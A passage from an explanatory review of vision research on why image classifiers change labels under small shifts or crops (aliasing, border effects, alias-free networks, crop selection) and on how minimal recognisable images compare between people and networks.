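$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i).$$

Here the $x_i$ are the positions kept and $B$ is a fixed interpolation curve. According to the sampling theorem, this works if the layer's sampling rate is at least twice the highest frequency in the response. For example, a pattern that repeats every eight pixels needs a sample at least every four pixels. With fewer samples, fine detail turns into a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing.

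Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling of a shiftable response is invariant. They add up both sides of the equation over all positions and change the order of the sums:

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i).$$

The constant $K$ is the sum of the interpolation curve, which is the same for every $x_i$. The sum over the kept positions is therefore the sum over all positions divided by $K$. Shifting the image does not change the sum over all positions, so it does not change the sum over the kept positions either.

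A designer can make a response shiftable by blurring it before subsampling, which removes detail too fine for the coarser grid. Azulay and Weiss treat pooling as a form of blurring and count five pooling operations in VGG-16's 16 layers, one in ResNet-50's 50 and five in InceptionResNetV2's 134. In the deeper layers of ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2, the sum of a feature map often changed considerably when the image shifted. However, the number of pooling operations poorly predicts how often a network's labels change, since the PyTorch versions of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 changed labels about equally often in the crop test.

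### Why blurring is not enough

Azulay and Weiss use a small example to show what blurring achieves and where it fails. It starts with a row of seven values containing a single spike, and a copy with the spike moved one position to the left.

| Step | Original | Shifted | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 and 16 |
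| Keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Set values of 5 or less to zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 | 0 and 6 |

Without the blur, keeping every second value would skip the original spike but include the shifted one, giving totals of 0 and 1. Blurring spreads the spike over enough positions that both totals are 8.

The last step represents a nonlinearity, an operation that networks apply to each value after a convolution. The usual one is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With a bias that subtracts 5 first, only values above 5 give a nonzero output. A standard ReLU would therefore output 1 where the table has 6, but the totals would still differ. Both rows are samples of the same smooth bump. The top of the bump falls between two samples in the original row and on a sample in the shifted row, so only the shifted row has a value above the threshold.

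A better blur does not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with an ideal low-pass filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest unchanged. After subsampling, both totals equal 1. A threshold between about 0.64 and 1 then preserves one signal and erases the other, because the sharp cutoff creates new fine detail after the filter has removed the old. Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights and biases.

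Richard Zhang proposed adding blur to standard networks in 2019. When Azulay and Weiss tested his anti-aliased versions on small photographs in a large frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 percent of the time, half the rate for ordinary modern networks.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, mapped the effect of blurring in more detail. They placed 200 cut-out objects at every position on a white background, so that the pixel content stayed the same, and compared the networks' internal representations between positions. For ordinary networks, the similarity rose and fell in a regular grid as the object moved, as expected from stride. Zhang's blurred versions weakened or removed the grid but made little difference for longer moves. A simple classifier could identify from ResNet-50's raw label scores whether an object was in the left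 or right half of the frame about 99 percent of the time, with or without anti-aliasing.

Removing subsampling altogether is more effective. Azulay and Weiss trained a small network without subsampling on CIFAR-10 and tested it on shrunken pictures in a black frame, a format absent from its training data. The picture's position did not affect the network's label, and accuracy was about 80 percent, close to that of the same design with subsampling. This is strong evidence that subsampling causes the sensitivity to shifts, but networks without it require too much computation to be practical for large photographs.

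### What training adds

A network with stride could still satisfy the sampling condition by learning filters that respond mainly to coarse patterns. Training on random crops encourages this, but Azulay and Weiss point out that it does so only for the training photographs. A network can reach zero training error if its output stays the same under small shifts of those photographs, even if small shifts of other images still change it.

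This matters because ImageNet photographs are framed so similarly. Photographers tend to centre an object and make it fill a typical share of the frame. Almost all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the dog's face. In more than 900 of the 1,000 categories, the positions and sizes of the objects were far from evenly spread.

To test whether learned invariance depends on such habits, Azulay and Weiss measured how typical each of 1,000 test photographs was, then moved the crop by one pixel. For each photograph, they averaged the correlations between ResNet-50's internal representation of it and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while a dog photographed from a distance among other objects scores low.

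The chance of a label change was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30 percent for the least typical. VGG-16 and InceptionResNetV2 followed the same pattern as ResNet-50, although the typicality scores came from ResNet-50 alone. The crops were of the kind used in training, so an unfamiliar black frame cannot explain the label changes.

Atypical photographs probably receive less confident labels, which are easier to overturn. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how sensitive the others were, but less well than typicality did. The average change in confidence was also larger for atypical photographs, so near-ties between labels don't fully explain the sensitivity. The evidence is still correlational. Distant dogs in crowded scenes are smaller and have more objects around them than dogs in close-ups, and such differences could make any classifier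 less stable.

Anti-aliased networks had the same weakness. They hardly ever changed their labels for typical photographs but did so up to 20 percent of the time for the least typical ones. Extra training on shifted pictures made networks steadier mainly on the kind of picture used in training, such as small pictures in a black frame or enlarged crops. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues call this memorising invariance and propose a design that is invariant by construction instead.

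### Pooling and the border

If only the picture's movement caused fragile recognition, a network that ignores position should have very few fragile regions. Srivastava and colleagues tested this with their small CIFAR-10 network. They enlarged the windows of its second pooling layer in steps, from three pixels to the whole map, and gave its convolutions a stride of one to preserve information about fine shifts. The larger windows did not reduce the network's accuracy.

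Researchers shrank pictures to 12 pixels a side, placed them at every position on a black background and moved them by one pixel. With small pooling windows, 75 percent of these moves changed the classifier's label. With the largest windows, only 10 percent did, mostly when the picture was near the edge of the background.

Srivastava and colleagues then cut 12-pixel regions out of the original pictures and moved the cropping window instead. Larger pooling windows reduced the number of fragile regions by only about 10 percent, leaving about 65 percent of all regions fragile. For this comparison, they counted label changes in both tests, but counting flips between right and wrong labels led to the same conclusion.

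This fits their explanation that pooling cannot cancel changes at the border. A maximum-pooling layer outputs only the strongest response to a pattern. A new line of pixels can produce a stronger response, and losing a line can remove the strongest one.

The two tests also differed in that the moved pictures were surrounded by black, while the enlarged crops filled the input. But pooling helped just as little in a control where the crops were not enlarged and were surrounded by zeros, so enlargement does not explain the result.

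Another difference is that the moved picture contains the whole object at low resolution, while a 12-pixel crop covers only 14 percent of a CIFAR-10 picture and may contain little more than a fragment. The network's label for a fragment may be close to a guess, so almost any disturbance could change it. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the sizes in the two tests are not directly comparable.

A single line of pixels also makes up a far larger share of such a small crop than of the crops in the beer bottle pair. The experiment shows that pooling cannot stop changes at the borders of small crops from altering the output, but it does not show how much such changes matter for large crops.

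Srivastava and colleagues compared VGG-16's feature maps for a correctly classified crop and its misclassified neighbour. The maps looked almost identical in the early layers and clearly different in the last ones. The network magnifies a small initial difference, and the comparison is consistent with that difference coming from either new content or a new alignment with the sampling grid.

### How separate are the two problems?

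Srivastava and colleagues contrast their crops with earlier work in which only the object changes location. They describe that work by quoting a sentence from Azulay and Weiss about pasting a photograph into a larger picture and moving it. The version of Azulay and Weiss's paper that they quote also reports a second experiment, which moved a crop window across the photograph while keeping the whole object in view, and many labels still changed. The revised version gives the crop test the same prominence as the other tests.

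The two groups were therefore studying partly the same phenomenon, since their crops overlap at large sizes, where the object is mostly in view and a shift replaces very little of the crop. At P = 0.2, much of an exhaustive search consists of fragments of the object, which the early crop test left out because it excluded any crop that cut into the object.

This overlap undermines the claim that fragile recognition is a newly discovered failure, but it doesn't show whether the causes differ. The most useful evidence on that question comes from large networks that do not respond to movement alone.

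### Networks built to ignore shifts

*Alias-Free Convnets* describes AFC, a network made by changing every operation in ConvNeXt that causes aliasing. Before each subsampling step, a filter removes all frequencies that the coarser grid can't represent. The network treats the image as if its opposite edges were joined, so a cyclic shift moves the image without otherwise changing it.

The sharp bend in nonlinearities such as ReLU creates arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can represent. AFC instead uses a quadratic function, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$, which at most doubles the highest frequency in its input. The network can therefore temporarily move the values to a finer grid, apply the function, filter out the frequencies too high for the original grid, and return to that grid without distorting the frequencies it keeps.

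The results match the small example with the spike. The unmodified network, also with joined edges, kept its label after 94.8 percent of random cyclic shifts by whole pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* reports 97.0 percent for a network with blurring, quadratic functions and the other changes, but without the finer grid. Adding the finer grid raised this to 100 percent, so more than half of the original failures remained until aliasing from the nonlinearity was addressed. The full network also kept every label after half-pixel shifts. The changes lowered accuracy from 82.1 to 81.0 percent and made training take about five times as long.

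An earlier method, adaptive polyphase sampling, leaves aliasing in place but uses the picture's content to choose which positions each layer keeps, so the grid moves with the picture. It achieves almost perfect stability under whole-pixel cyclic shifts with no loss of accuracy. For half-pixel shifts, which a moving camera constantly produces, its consistency was only 93.2 percent, compared with 92.0 percent for the unmodified network.

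Neither guarantee covers a moved crop window, and no design could provide one for every shift, because the object may leave the frame. AFC still did better there too, measured by the share of photographs that a network classified correctly at every window position within ten pixels. Its score was 2.9 percentage points higher than that of the unmodified network with joined edges and 2 points higher than that of the adaptive method.

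Michaeli and Soudry extended the approach to vision transformers in 2025. Standard attention compares each patch of a picture with every other patch, and its results change in complicated ways when the contents of the patches move. Their Alias-Free ViT instead compares feature channels, multiplying two channels position by position and adding up the products. When the picture moves, both channels move with it, so the sum stays the same.

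They kept a conventional nonlinearity because quadratic and cubic functions reduced the accuracy of a small version from 70.4 to 65.8 percent. This choice makes the guarantee only approximate. The larger version kept its label after 99.5 percent of whole-pixel cyclic shifts, compared with 91.4 percent for the transformer it was based on. Its accuracy was 81.8 percent, and the transformer's was 82.0 percent.

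In Michaeli and Soudry's worst-case test, which shifted crops by up to six pixels, the Alias-Free ViT consistently outperformed the unmodified model, as well as a version with adaptive sampling and three other transformers, one of them more than three times its size. Removing aliasing thus helps with shifted crops in transformers as well as in convolutional networks. Training the Alias-Free ViT took 487 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 69 hours for the unmodified model.

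### Choosing the crop before classifying

Shifman and Weiss change the network's input and leave the network itself unchanged. Two photographs that differ by a one-pixel shift share almost all their smaller crops. If the software picks the same crop from both, the classifier receives identical pixels and must produce the same output.

Robust Inference by Crop Selection (RICS) gives every crop of a fixed size a score that depends only on the crop's pixels. It discards crops at the edge of the range of positions and any that score lower than one of their eight neighbours, then passes the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier. The score need not identify the object. One version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds the results, and applies a modulo function, which keeps only a remainder. Another uses a filter that responds to blobs of a certain size.

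The guarantee comes from counting crops. A photograph $n$ pixels wide has $n-k+1$ positions along each axis for a crop $k$ pixels wide. If an opponent can shift the photograph by up to $\Delta$ pixels in any direction, all the shifted versions together contain $n-k+1+2\Delta$ positions along each axis, of which $n-k+1-2\Delta$ appear in every version. If the highest score is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it falls in the shared area gives a lower bound on worst-case robustness:

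$$\text{worst-case robustness} \ge \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For $n = 256$, $k = 150$ and $\Delta = 1$, the bound is $(105/109)^2$, or 92.8 percent, which Shifman and Weiss round to "at least 93%". It applies to any classifier, however fragile. It is an average over photographs, so it may not hold for a particular one, and it covers only shifts by whole pixels.

Shifman and Weiss selected 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel pictures, for which the bound is 91.0 percent. Robustness exceeded this bound because a classifier often gives the same label even when the selected crop changes. With the blob filter, DINOv2 kept its label under every one-pixel shift for 98.8 percent of photographs, up from 93.5 percent. It kept its nearest neighbour under every such shift for 95.1 percent, up from 62.4 percent.

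The drawback of this method is that the classifier receives only 39 percent of the picture's area. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1 percent to 82.7 percent with random scoring and 82.4 percent with the blob filter, somewhat more than the 1 percent drop quoted in the study's abstract. The small ConvNeXt lost about five points. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss compared with ordinary testing if the method selects 224-pixel crops from 256-pixel pictures, but the bound would then be only $(31/35)^2$, or 78 percent. Larger shifts also weaken the bound, which was 42 percent in their experiments for shifts of up to nine pixels.

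RICS is a useful remedy but reveals little about why the output changes. When it selects the same crop before and after a shift, it removes the new line of pixels at the border and also restores the object's alignment with the network's grid, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters.

### How much each cause explains

AFC can separate the effect of the shift itself from the effect of new content at the image's edge. Its output doesn't change at all under a cyclic shift, which differs from a moved window only in what fills the edge. Any change in AFC's output under a moved window must therefore come from the new content there.

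Shifman and Weiss found that for about 10 percent of photographs, at least one single-pixel shift of the window changed AFC's nearest neighbour, and for 2.7 percent, at least one changed the label. A network can thus be perfectly invariant to cyclic shifts and still be fragile. This supports the core of Srivastava and colleagues' argument, using full-size photographs and a far stronger network than theirs.

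The comparison with the standard small ConvNeXt, on which AFC is based, is less favourable to the idea that the problems are independent. These are the percentages of photographs whose label changed under at least one shift in the allowed range:

| Largest shift allowed | ConvNeXt-T | AFC | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 10.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 pixels | 17.6 | 6.3 | 64% |
| 5 pixels | 21.2 | 8.9 | 58% |
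| 9 pixels | 24.8 | 12.3 | 50% |

Removing aliasing appears to eliminate up to about three quarters of the label changes caused by one-pixel shifts of large crops. The benefit shrinks as the crop window moves further and takes in more new content, as expected if content at the border causes the rest.

The split is rough. AFC also handles edges differently from the standard ConvNeXt, which pads them with zeros. *Alias-Free Convnets* found that the standard version was the least robust of the networks it tested under moved windows, so some of the 73 percent may be due to the edge handling. Filtering may also have made AFC less responsive to new content. If so, the border matters more in ordinary networks than AFC's remaining failures suggest.

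In small crops, changes at the border account for more of the fragility, relative to the network's sensitivity to position. One line of pixels makes up a larger share of the picture, and the crop may hold only a fragment of the object. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most regions stayed fragile even after pooling had removed most of the sensitivity to position. No comparable figures exist for an alias-free network on small ImageNet crops, so the share due to each cause at P = 0.2 is unknown.

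Networks learn to tolerate small shifts of typical pictures but remain sensitive to shifts of unusual ones. Training therefore determines which photographs are susceptible to the failures, rather than accounting for a separate share of them. Many regions in an exhaustive search are off-centre fragments that no photographer would have chosen, so networks are probably sensitive to small shifts of them.

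Srivastava and colleagues are therefore right that invariance to position would not fix fragile recognition, but "independent" is too strong a word for shifts of large crops, because the two problems share a major cause there. Whether they are independent for shrinks is still unknown, because none of these tests of modified networks made the crop window smaller.

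## Do people and networks fail on the same images?

Researchers have tested whether people and networks fail on the same images by showing people the patches on which a network fails, or by running similar searches on people and networks and comparing the results. None of the experiments that trace fragile recognition to stride or to changes at a crop's border involved people.

### Forty fragile crops shown to people

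Srivastava and colleagues drew 40 shrink FRIs at random from their ImageNet results. Each was a region that a network had classified correctly, paired with a slightly smaller crop on which the network failed. They resized all the images to 100 by 100 pixels and showed the two versions to separate groups of 20 people on Mechanical Turk, who chose among ten broad categories such as "monkey" or "boat". On average, people's success rates differed by 14.5 percent between the two versions, and the network's confidence differed by 56 percent.

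Near-ties cannot explain the network's 56 percent. The top-5 rule always counts a label with confidence above one sixth, so average confidence in the true label must have fallen from at least 56 percent to 17 percent or less.

The human figure is harder to interpret, because Srivastava and colleagues don't say whether a rise in one pair cancelled a fall in another when they averaged the differences. If half of all people can recognise a crop and the cut makes no difference to them, two groups of 20 will still differ by about 13 percentage points on average, because they contain different people. So if the average ignored the direction of each difference, chance would account for much of the 14.5 points. If rises and falls cancelled, chance differences would nearly average out over 40 pairs, and the two-pixel cut would really have lowered people's recognition rate by about 14.5 points. That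 seems a lot for pictures so hard to tell apart, so the cut probably affected people less than the published figure suggests.

Comparing people's accuracy with a network's confidence is also awkward. The network's accuracy gap is 100 percentage points, because it got every first crop right and every second crop wrong, but that is the result for only one network. The share of 20 separately trained networks that recognise each crop would be a closer match for a group's accuracy.

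The network's large gap was also guaranteed, because the researchers chose pairs that produced one. Most regions are not FRIs, so a random sample of crops would have produced a much smaller gap. The experiment is good evidence that people do not share these failures. To show that people are steadier than the network in general, the researchers would have had to test both on crops chosen without regard to how either performed.

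People also had the easier task. A network was marked wrong if it replaced "macaque" with the names of other monkeys, but a person could answer "monkey" both times and be marked right. Adding up the network's confidence over all the monkey labels would have made the tasks more alike. Srivastava and colleagues also report the difference between people's success rates but not the rates themselves. If people recognised few of the crops in either version, the difference could only be small.

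### Six pictures searched by people and networks

Srivastava and colleagues also ran their search on six of the ten pictures that Ullman and colleagues had used with people. At matching region sizes, the pictures had an average of 5.3 minimal images each for people and 13.4 for networks.

These counts depend on how many patches each search tried. People saw about 355 patches per picture, counting all sizes. A network can test every position of a crop, and a crop with P = 0.4 has 961 positions even in a 50 by 50 pixel copy. The network's 13.4 minimal images are therefore at most 1.4 percent of the crops tested. People's 5.3 are at least 1.5 percent of the patches they saw, and more if only some of the 355 were the right size. But the human search followed only the branches that people recognised, which raises the human percentage. So neither the raw counts nor the percentages show whether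 people or networks are more fragile.

The network search also took much smaller steps, so several neighbouring crops could each qualify as a minimal image because of the same feature. A search with large steps would probably count that feature only once.

The two sets also lay in different places. Srivastava and colleagues measured this with intersection over union, the area or number of positions that two maps share divided by the total that either covers:

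$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap was below 6 percent for every picture. A crop with P = 0.4 covers 16 percent of a square picture, so if the maps showed whole crops, five human crops and thirteen network crops would normally overlap far more than that. The maps therefore probably mark only the centre of each crop, as FRI maps do. On such maps, two crops one pixel apart don't overlap at all. Even if every human minimal image coincided with a network one, the overlap would be only about 40 percent (5.3 divided by 13.4).

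The published examples are better evidence than the 6 percent figure that people's minimal images and the network's are in different places. In the picture of an eagle, people's minimal images centred on the head and the wing, while the network's contained mostly background, so the two sets would not match even with one pixel of tolerance.

### Minimal patches for a network

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum ran a search closer to the human one, using the networks they had trained on patches of small greyscale images in ten classes. They looked for two kinds of patch. The minimal recognisable patch, or MRP, comes from the smallest patch size at which the system still labels the whole image correctly. It is the highest-scoring patch of that size, so each image has only one. A computational minimal image, or cMIRC, is minimal only in its own surroundings. The network must recognise it with a confidence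 above 0.5 and must fail to reach that level on all nine patches that result from cutting two pixels off each side length:

$$\text{conf}(p) > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{conf}(p_i) \le 0.5 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, 9.$$

Measuring confidence took some care. Training had taught the networks about the most informative patches, so they gave arbitrary scores to dull ones, and softmax could turn those into high confidence. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum therefore took only the correct class's score, $s_p^c$, from the patch itself. For each wrong class $j$ they used $m_j$, a typical value of the highest score that such a class gets anywhere in an image:

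$$\text{conf}(p) = \frac{e^{s_p^c}}{e^{s_p^c} + \sum_{j \ne c} e^{m_j}}.$$

A blank patch now gets low confidence because its score for the correct class is low. The drawback is that a patch can count as a recognisable bird even if the network gives it an unusually high score for "frog".

They found 51.5 cMIRCs per image on average, but only 20.6 after removing those that were one pixel away from another. The second figure is close to the 15 or so that people had per picture. If the same proportion of the 13.4 network minimal images in the six-picture comparison were near-duplicates, about 5.4 would remain, almost exactly the human figure in that comparison. Nobody has checked whether the proportion is the same for those pictures, but the comparison needs some correction for near-duplicates.

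Network confidence fell by an average of 0.64 between a cMIRC and the smaller version, out of nine, that scored highest. This is a cautious measure, since confidence fell at least as far for the other eight. For people, the average drop was 0.57, even when measured to the smaller version they recognized least well. The reductions were also proportionally similar for networks and people, because two pixels are a large share of such small patches. A network's confidence can therefore drop sharply without the tiny steps that Srivastava and colleagues used.

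Fonaryov and Lindenbaum then tested their networks on people's minimal images from two pictures in the 2016 study, an aeroplane and a bird. They estimated the patches' positions by eye from the published paper, enlarged or reduced each patch to 32 by 32 pixels, and compared it with 49 crops of 26 by 26 pixels. They repeated this with the network for each patch size and kept the largest drop. Although that choice favours large drops, the average was only 0.11 and the maximum 0.3.

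They attribute the difference to the task, since their networks chose among ten known classes while people could name any object. With so few options, a small clue is often enough. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum point out in an earlier draft that a single blue pixel can narrow the choice to a fish, a bird or an aeroplane. A person needs a larger and more detailed patch, which may still contain far more than the network needs after a slight cut. The network's recognition would drop only after several more cuts.

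An early problem in their work supports this account. They began with the standard CIFAR-10 classes, which include both cars and trucks, and found that with small patches the network often failed to recognise one class of a similar pair, since a wheel, for example, could belong to either. They replaced several classes to avoid this, so they knew that the choice of labels affects how small a recognisable patch can be. However, they did not train a network with more classes to see whether its minimal patches were closer to people's. They also report only the drop in confidence for the human patches, not the starting confidence. If their explanation is right, confidence should have been high before and after the cut, but the drop would also be small if the network had recognised neither version.

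### Measuring the recognition gap again

A network with 1,000 labels also shows a sharp drop in recognition when the minimal images are selected using the network itself. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* measured the recognition gap for BagNet-33 on such images, using 20 percent steps as in the human study. The average gap on the 2016 pictures was 0.99 ± 0.01. For a picture of glasses, confidence fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. The gap was also large on photographs from ImageNet, and it stayed about the same when the search considered every position of the smaller crop instead of only the four corners.

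The search could start only from pictures that BagNet-33 recognised with a probability of at least 0.5. One of the ten pictures, an eye, has no matching ImageNet label, and only three of the other nine met the threshold. About 60 percent of the 1,000 ImageNet photographs met it. The 0.99 therefore applies only to pictures that the network already recognised well.

The human figure of 0.71 also comes from selected cases. *Five points to check* reports, from correspondence about the 2016 study, that Ullman and colleagues averaged only pairs in which more than 65 percent of people recognised the minimal image and fewer than 20 percent recognised the reduced version. Every pair therefore had a gap above 0.45, which explains the high average.

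Arranging the results by who selected the patches and who looked at them makes the pattern clear:

| Patches selected by | Drop in people | Drop in networks |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 on average, 0.71 for selected pairs (Ullman and colleagues) | 0.14 (Ullman and colleagues), 0.11 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum) |
| A network | 0.145 (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.56 (Srivastava and colleagues), 0.64 (Fonaryov and Lindenbaum), 0.99 (*Five points to check*) |

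These numbers are in different units, so small differences between them mean little. But people and networks both drop sharply on patches selected for their own failures and only slightly on patches selected for the other's failures. Selection would produce this pattern even if people and networks were equally sensitive overall but failed on different patches.

The table also undermines Ullman and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack features critical for recognition. *Five points to check* applies the same reasoning to the bottom row. Cuts that make a network fail barely affect people, so people would also have to lack such features, which is absurd.

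### Exchanging reduced images

A drop shows where recognition fails, but not whether one system can recognise images that the other only just recognises. Carrasco, Hogan and Pérez (2020), in *Laconic Image Classification*, tested this on 300 ImageNet pictures in 20 everyday classes. They reduced each picture's colours, resolution, visible area or all three, and looked for the version with the least information that an observer could still classify. They measured information by the size of the picture file after lossless compression.

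For four networks, the software removed information from the full picture as long as the label stayed correct. People would have remembered the full picture, so they started with almost nothing (for crops, the central pixel) and added information until they felt able to name the object. Of 1,722 answers, 1,340 were correct and supplied a minimal picture.

Compared with the best network, SENet-ResNet-50, people needed only 54 to 59 percent as much information when the researchers reduced colours or resolution. With crops, they needed 143 percent. Carrasco and colleagues then gave each observer's minimal pictures to the others. Here is how often the recipients classified them correctly:

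| What the researchers reduced | People, on the best network's pictures | The other three networks, on the best network's pictures | The best network, on people's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 91% | 37–77% | 42% |
| Resolution | 86% | 9–35% | 29% |
| Visible area | 76% | 2–4% | 42% |
| All three | 74% | 1–12% | 35% |

People clearly did better on the network's pictures than the network did on people's, but the advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. To exclude careless participants, Carrasco and colleagues discarded any session with an accuracy below 75.3 percent, which also removed careful participants who failed to recognise the pictures. There is also no figure for how well people classify one another's minimal pictures. If a second person recognised only 80 percent of them, the network's 42 percent would look somewhat less poor.

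People classified 76 percent of the network's minimal crops correctly, which is hard to reconcile with the other result for crops, that people needed 43 percent more information than the network. The method of adding information probably overestimated what people need, because they had to enlarge the crop in coarse steps from a centre that might not contain the object, and they could wait until they felt sure. Carrasco and colleagues suspect that the controls for crops confused people, because the pictures with all three reductions ended up no smaller than those with only one.

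People may also be poor judges of which parts of a picture help them classify it. In a 2019 study cited by Carrasco and colleagues, Zijian Zhang and colleagues cut pictures along the outlines of objects and let either people or networks pick the most useful segments. People classified pictures better from the segments picked by networks than from those picked by people.

The middle column of the table matters most for comparing people with networks, because it shows how much networks differ from one another. The other three networks recognised almost none of the best network's minimal crops. If a mismatch in minimal crops showed that two systems see in fundamentally different ways, we would have to say the same of these four networks. Some of the mismatch comes from unequal ability, since the best network recognised 60 to 82 percent of the others' minimal crops.

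### A recent comparison with video

Newer models still show small drops on patches selected by people. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped 36 short kitchen videos until fewer than half of viewers could name the action. They compared 4,360 participants with Side4Video, a model built on a vision transformer trained on images and text. Between a minimal crop and its smaller versions, human recognition fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The model's confidence changed less, ranging from a 2-point rise to a 19-point fall.

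The design repeats the main weaknesses of the 2016 test. People selected the crops, and the model never searched for its own. The researchers also chose half of the videos because another model of similar accuracy had failed to rank the right action among its top five guesses. Three of the actions, inserting, peeling and serving, occur only in these hard videos. The model's confidence for those actions fell by less than half a point, probably because it was already close to zero. For the action "put", the researchers had to lower the confidence threshold to 0.15 before the model accepted as many minimal crops as people recognised.

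The largest fall, 19 points, was for "turn on", which occurs only in the easy videos. "Cut" also occurs only in the easy videos but fell just 1.2 points, so difficulty does not fully explain the size of the falls. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues conclude that people depend on a few decisive details, such as a hand touching an object, while the model relies more on the surroundings. This is consistent with the eagle example, where the network's fragile crops contained mostly background.

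### Are the sharp drops the same phenomenon?

Neither the human search nor Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's search for cMIRCs required a sharp drop in recognition. A patch that 51 percent of people recognise would count as minimal if 49 percent recognised each reduced version, and the network's confidence in a cMIRC could fall from just 0.51 to 0.49. But the typical drop in both was more than half of the full range. This is the best reason to think that people and networks have something in common. Recognition in both can depend on a small piece of evidence, and without it the rest of the patch fits too many other things.

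Confidence makes this similarity look closer than it is. Multiplying a network's raw scores by ten keeps their order, so its labels don't change, but it pushes most confidences towards 0 or 1, which makes drops look steeper. *Five points to check* notes that networks tend to be overconfident. The share of people who recognise a horse can't be rescaled this way. So BagNet-33's gap of 0.99 in confidence doesn't show that it is more sensitive than people, whose recognition rate has a gap of 0.71.

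BagNet-33 and the patch networks pass information in one direction only, yet they also show sharp drops in recognition. A sharp drop in people is therefore not enough to show that the brain sends a guess back for checking. Evidence for such feedback has to come from other sources, such as viewing times and brain recordings. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum go further and suggest that human perception might work in a simple feed-forward way. That suggestion also needs separate evidence, because two systems can produce the same drop by different means.

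Srivastava and colleagues argue instead that fragility in networks is fundamentally different from fragility in people, because it differs in size, position and frequency. The evidence on frequency is the weakest, since the counts depend heavily on how many crops each search tried and how it treated near-duplicates. The evidence on position is stronger, but it doesn't necessarily show a difference in process, because two networks of similar design, or one design trained with ten labels and then with a thousand, could also have their minimal images in different places.

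The most convincing difference is the size of the regions where people and networks fail. ResNet had fragile regions even at P = 0.8, where a two-pixel cut removes only about 1 percent of the area. People's minimal images averaged about 15 samples a side in pictures 50 samples a side, or P = 0.3, although each step of the human search removed far more of the area. This mismatch in step size undermines the comparison of counts but strengthens the comparison of sizes, because people still recognized large patches after larger cuts than those that made the network fail. However, the human search covered only ten pictures and few large patches, so it could have missed failures as rare as ResNet's at that size.

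The results for resolution also suggest a real difference in the information people and networks use. People needed only slightly more than half as much information as the best network, and the controls for that test were simple enough to raise no obvious problems. Carrasco and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, which blurring destroys before it destroys an object's outline. But that would be a difference in learned features, which different training might remove.

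Agreement between observers may matter more than the steepness of the drop. The large human gap depends on most people losing the object at the same step. Carrasco and colleagues' networks failed at very different points, so a group of them might well decline gradually on a given patch even if each one fails abruptly. However, those networks differed in design and ability. Training 20 copies of one network from different random starting points and recording the share that recognise each patch would give a gap in the same units as the human one.
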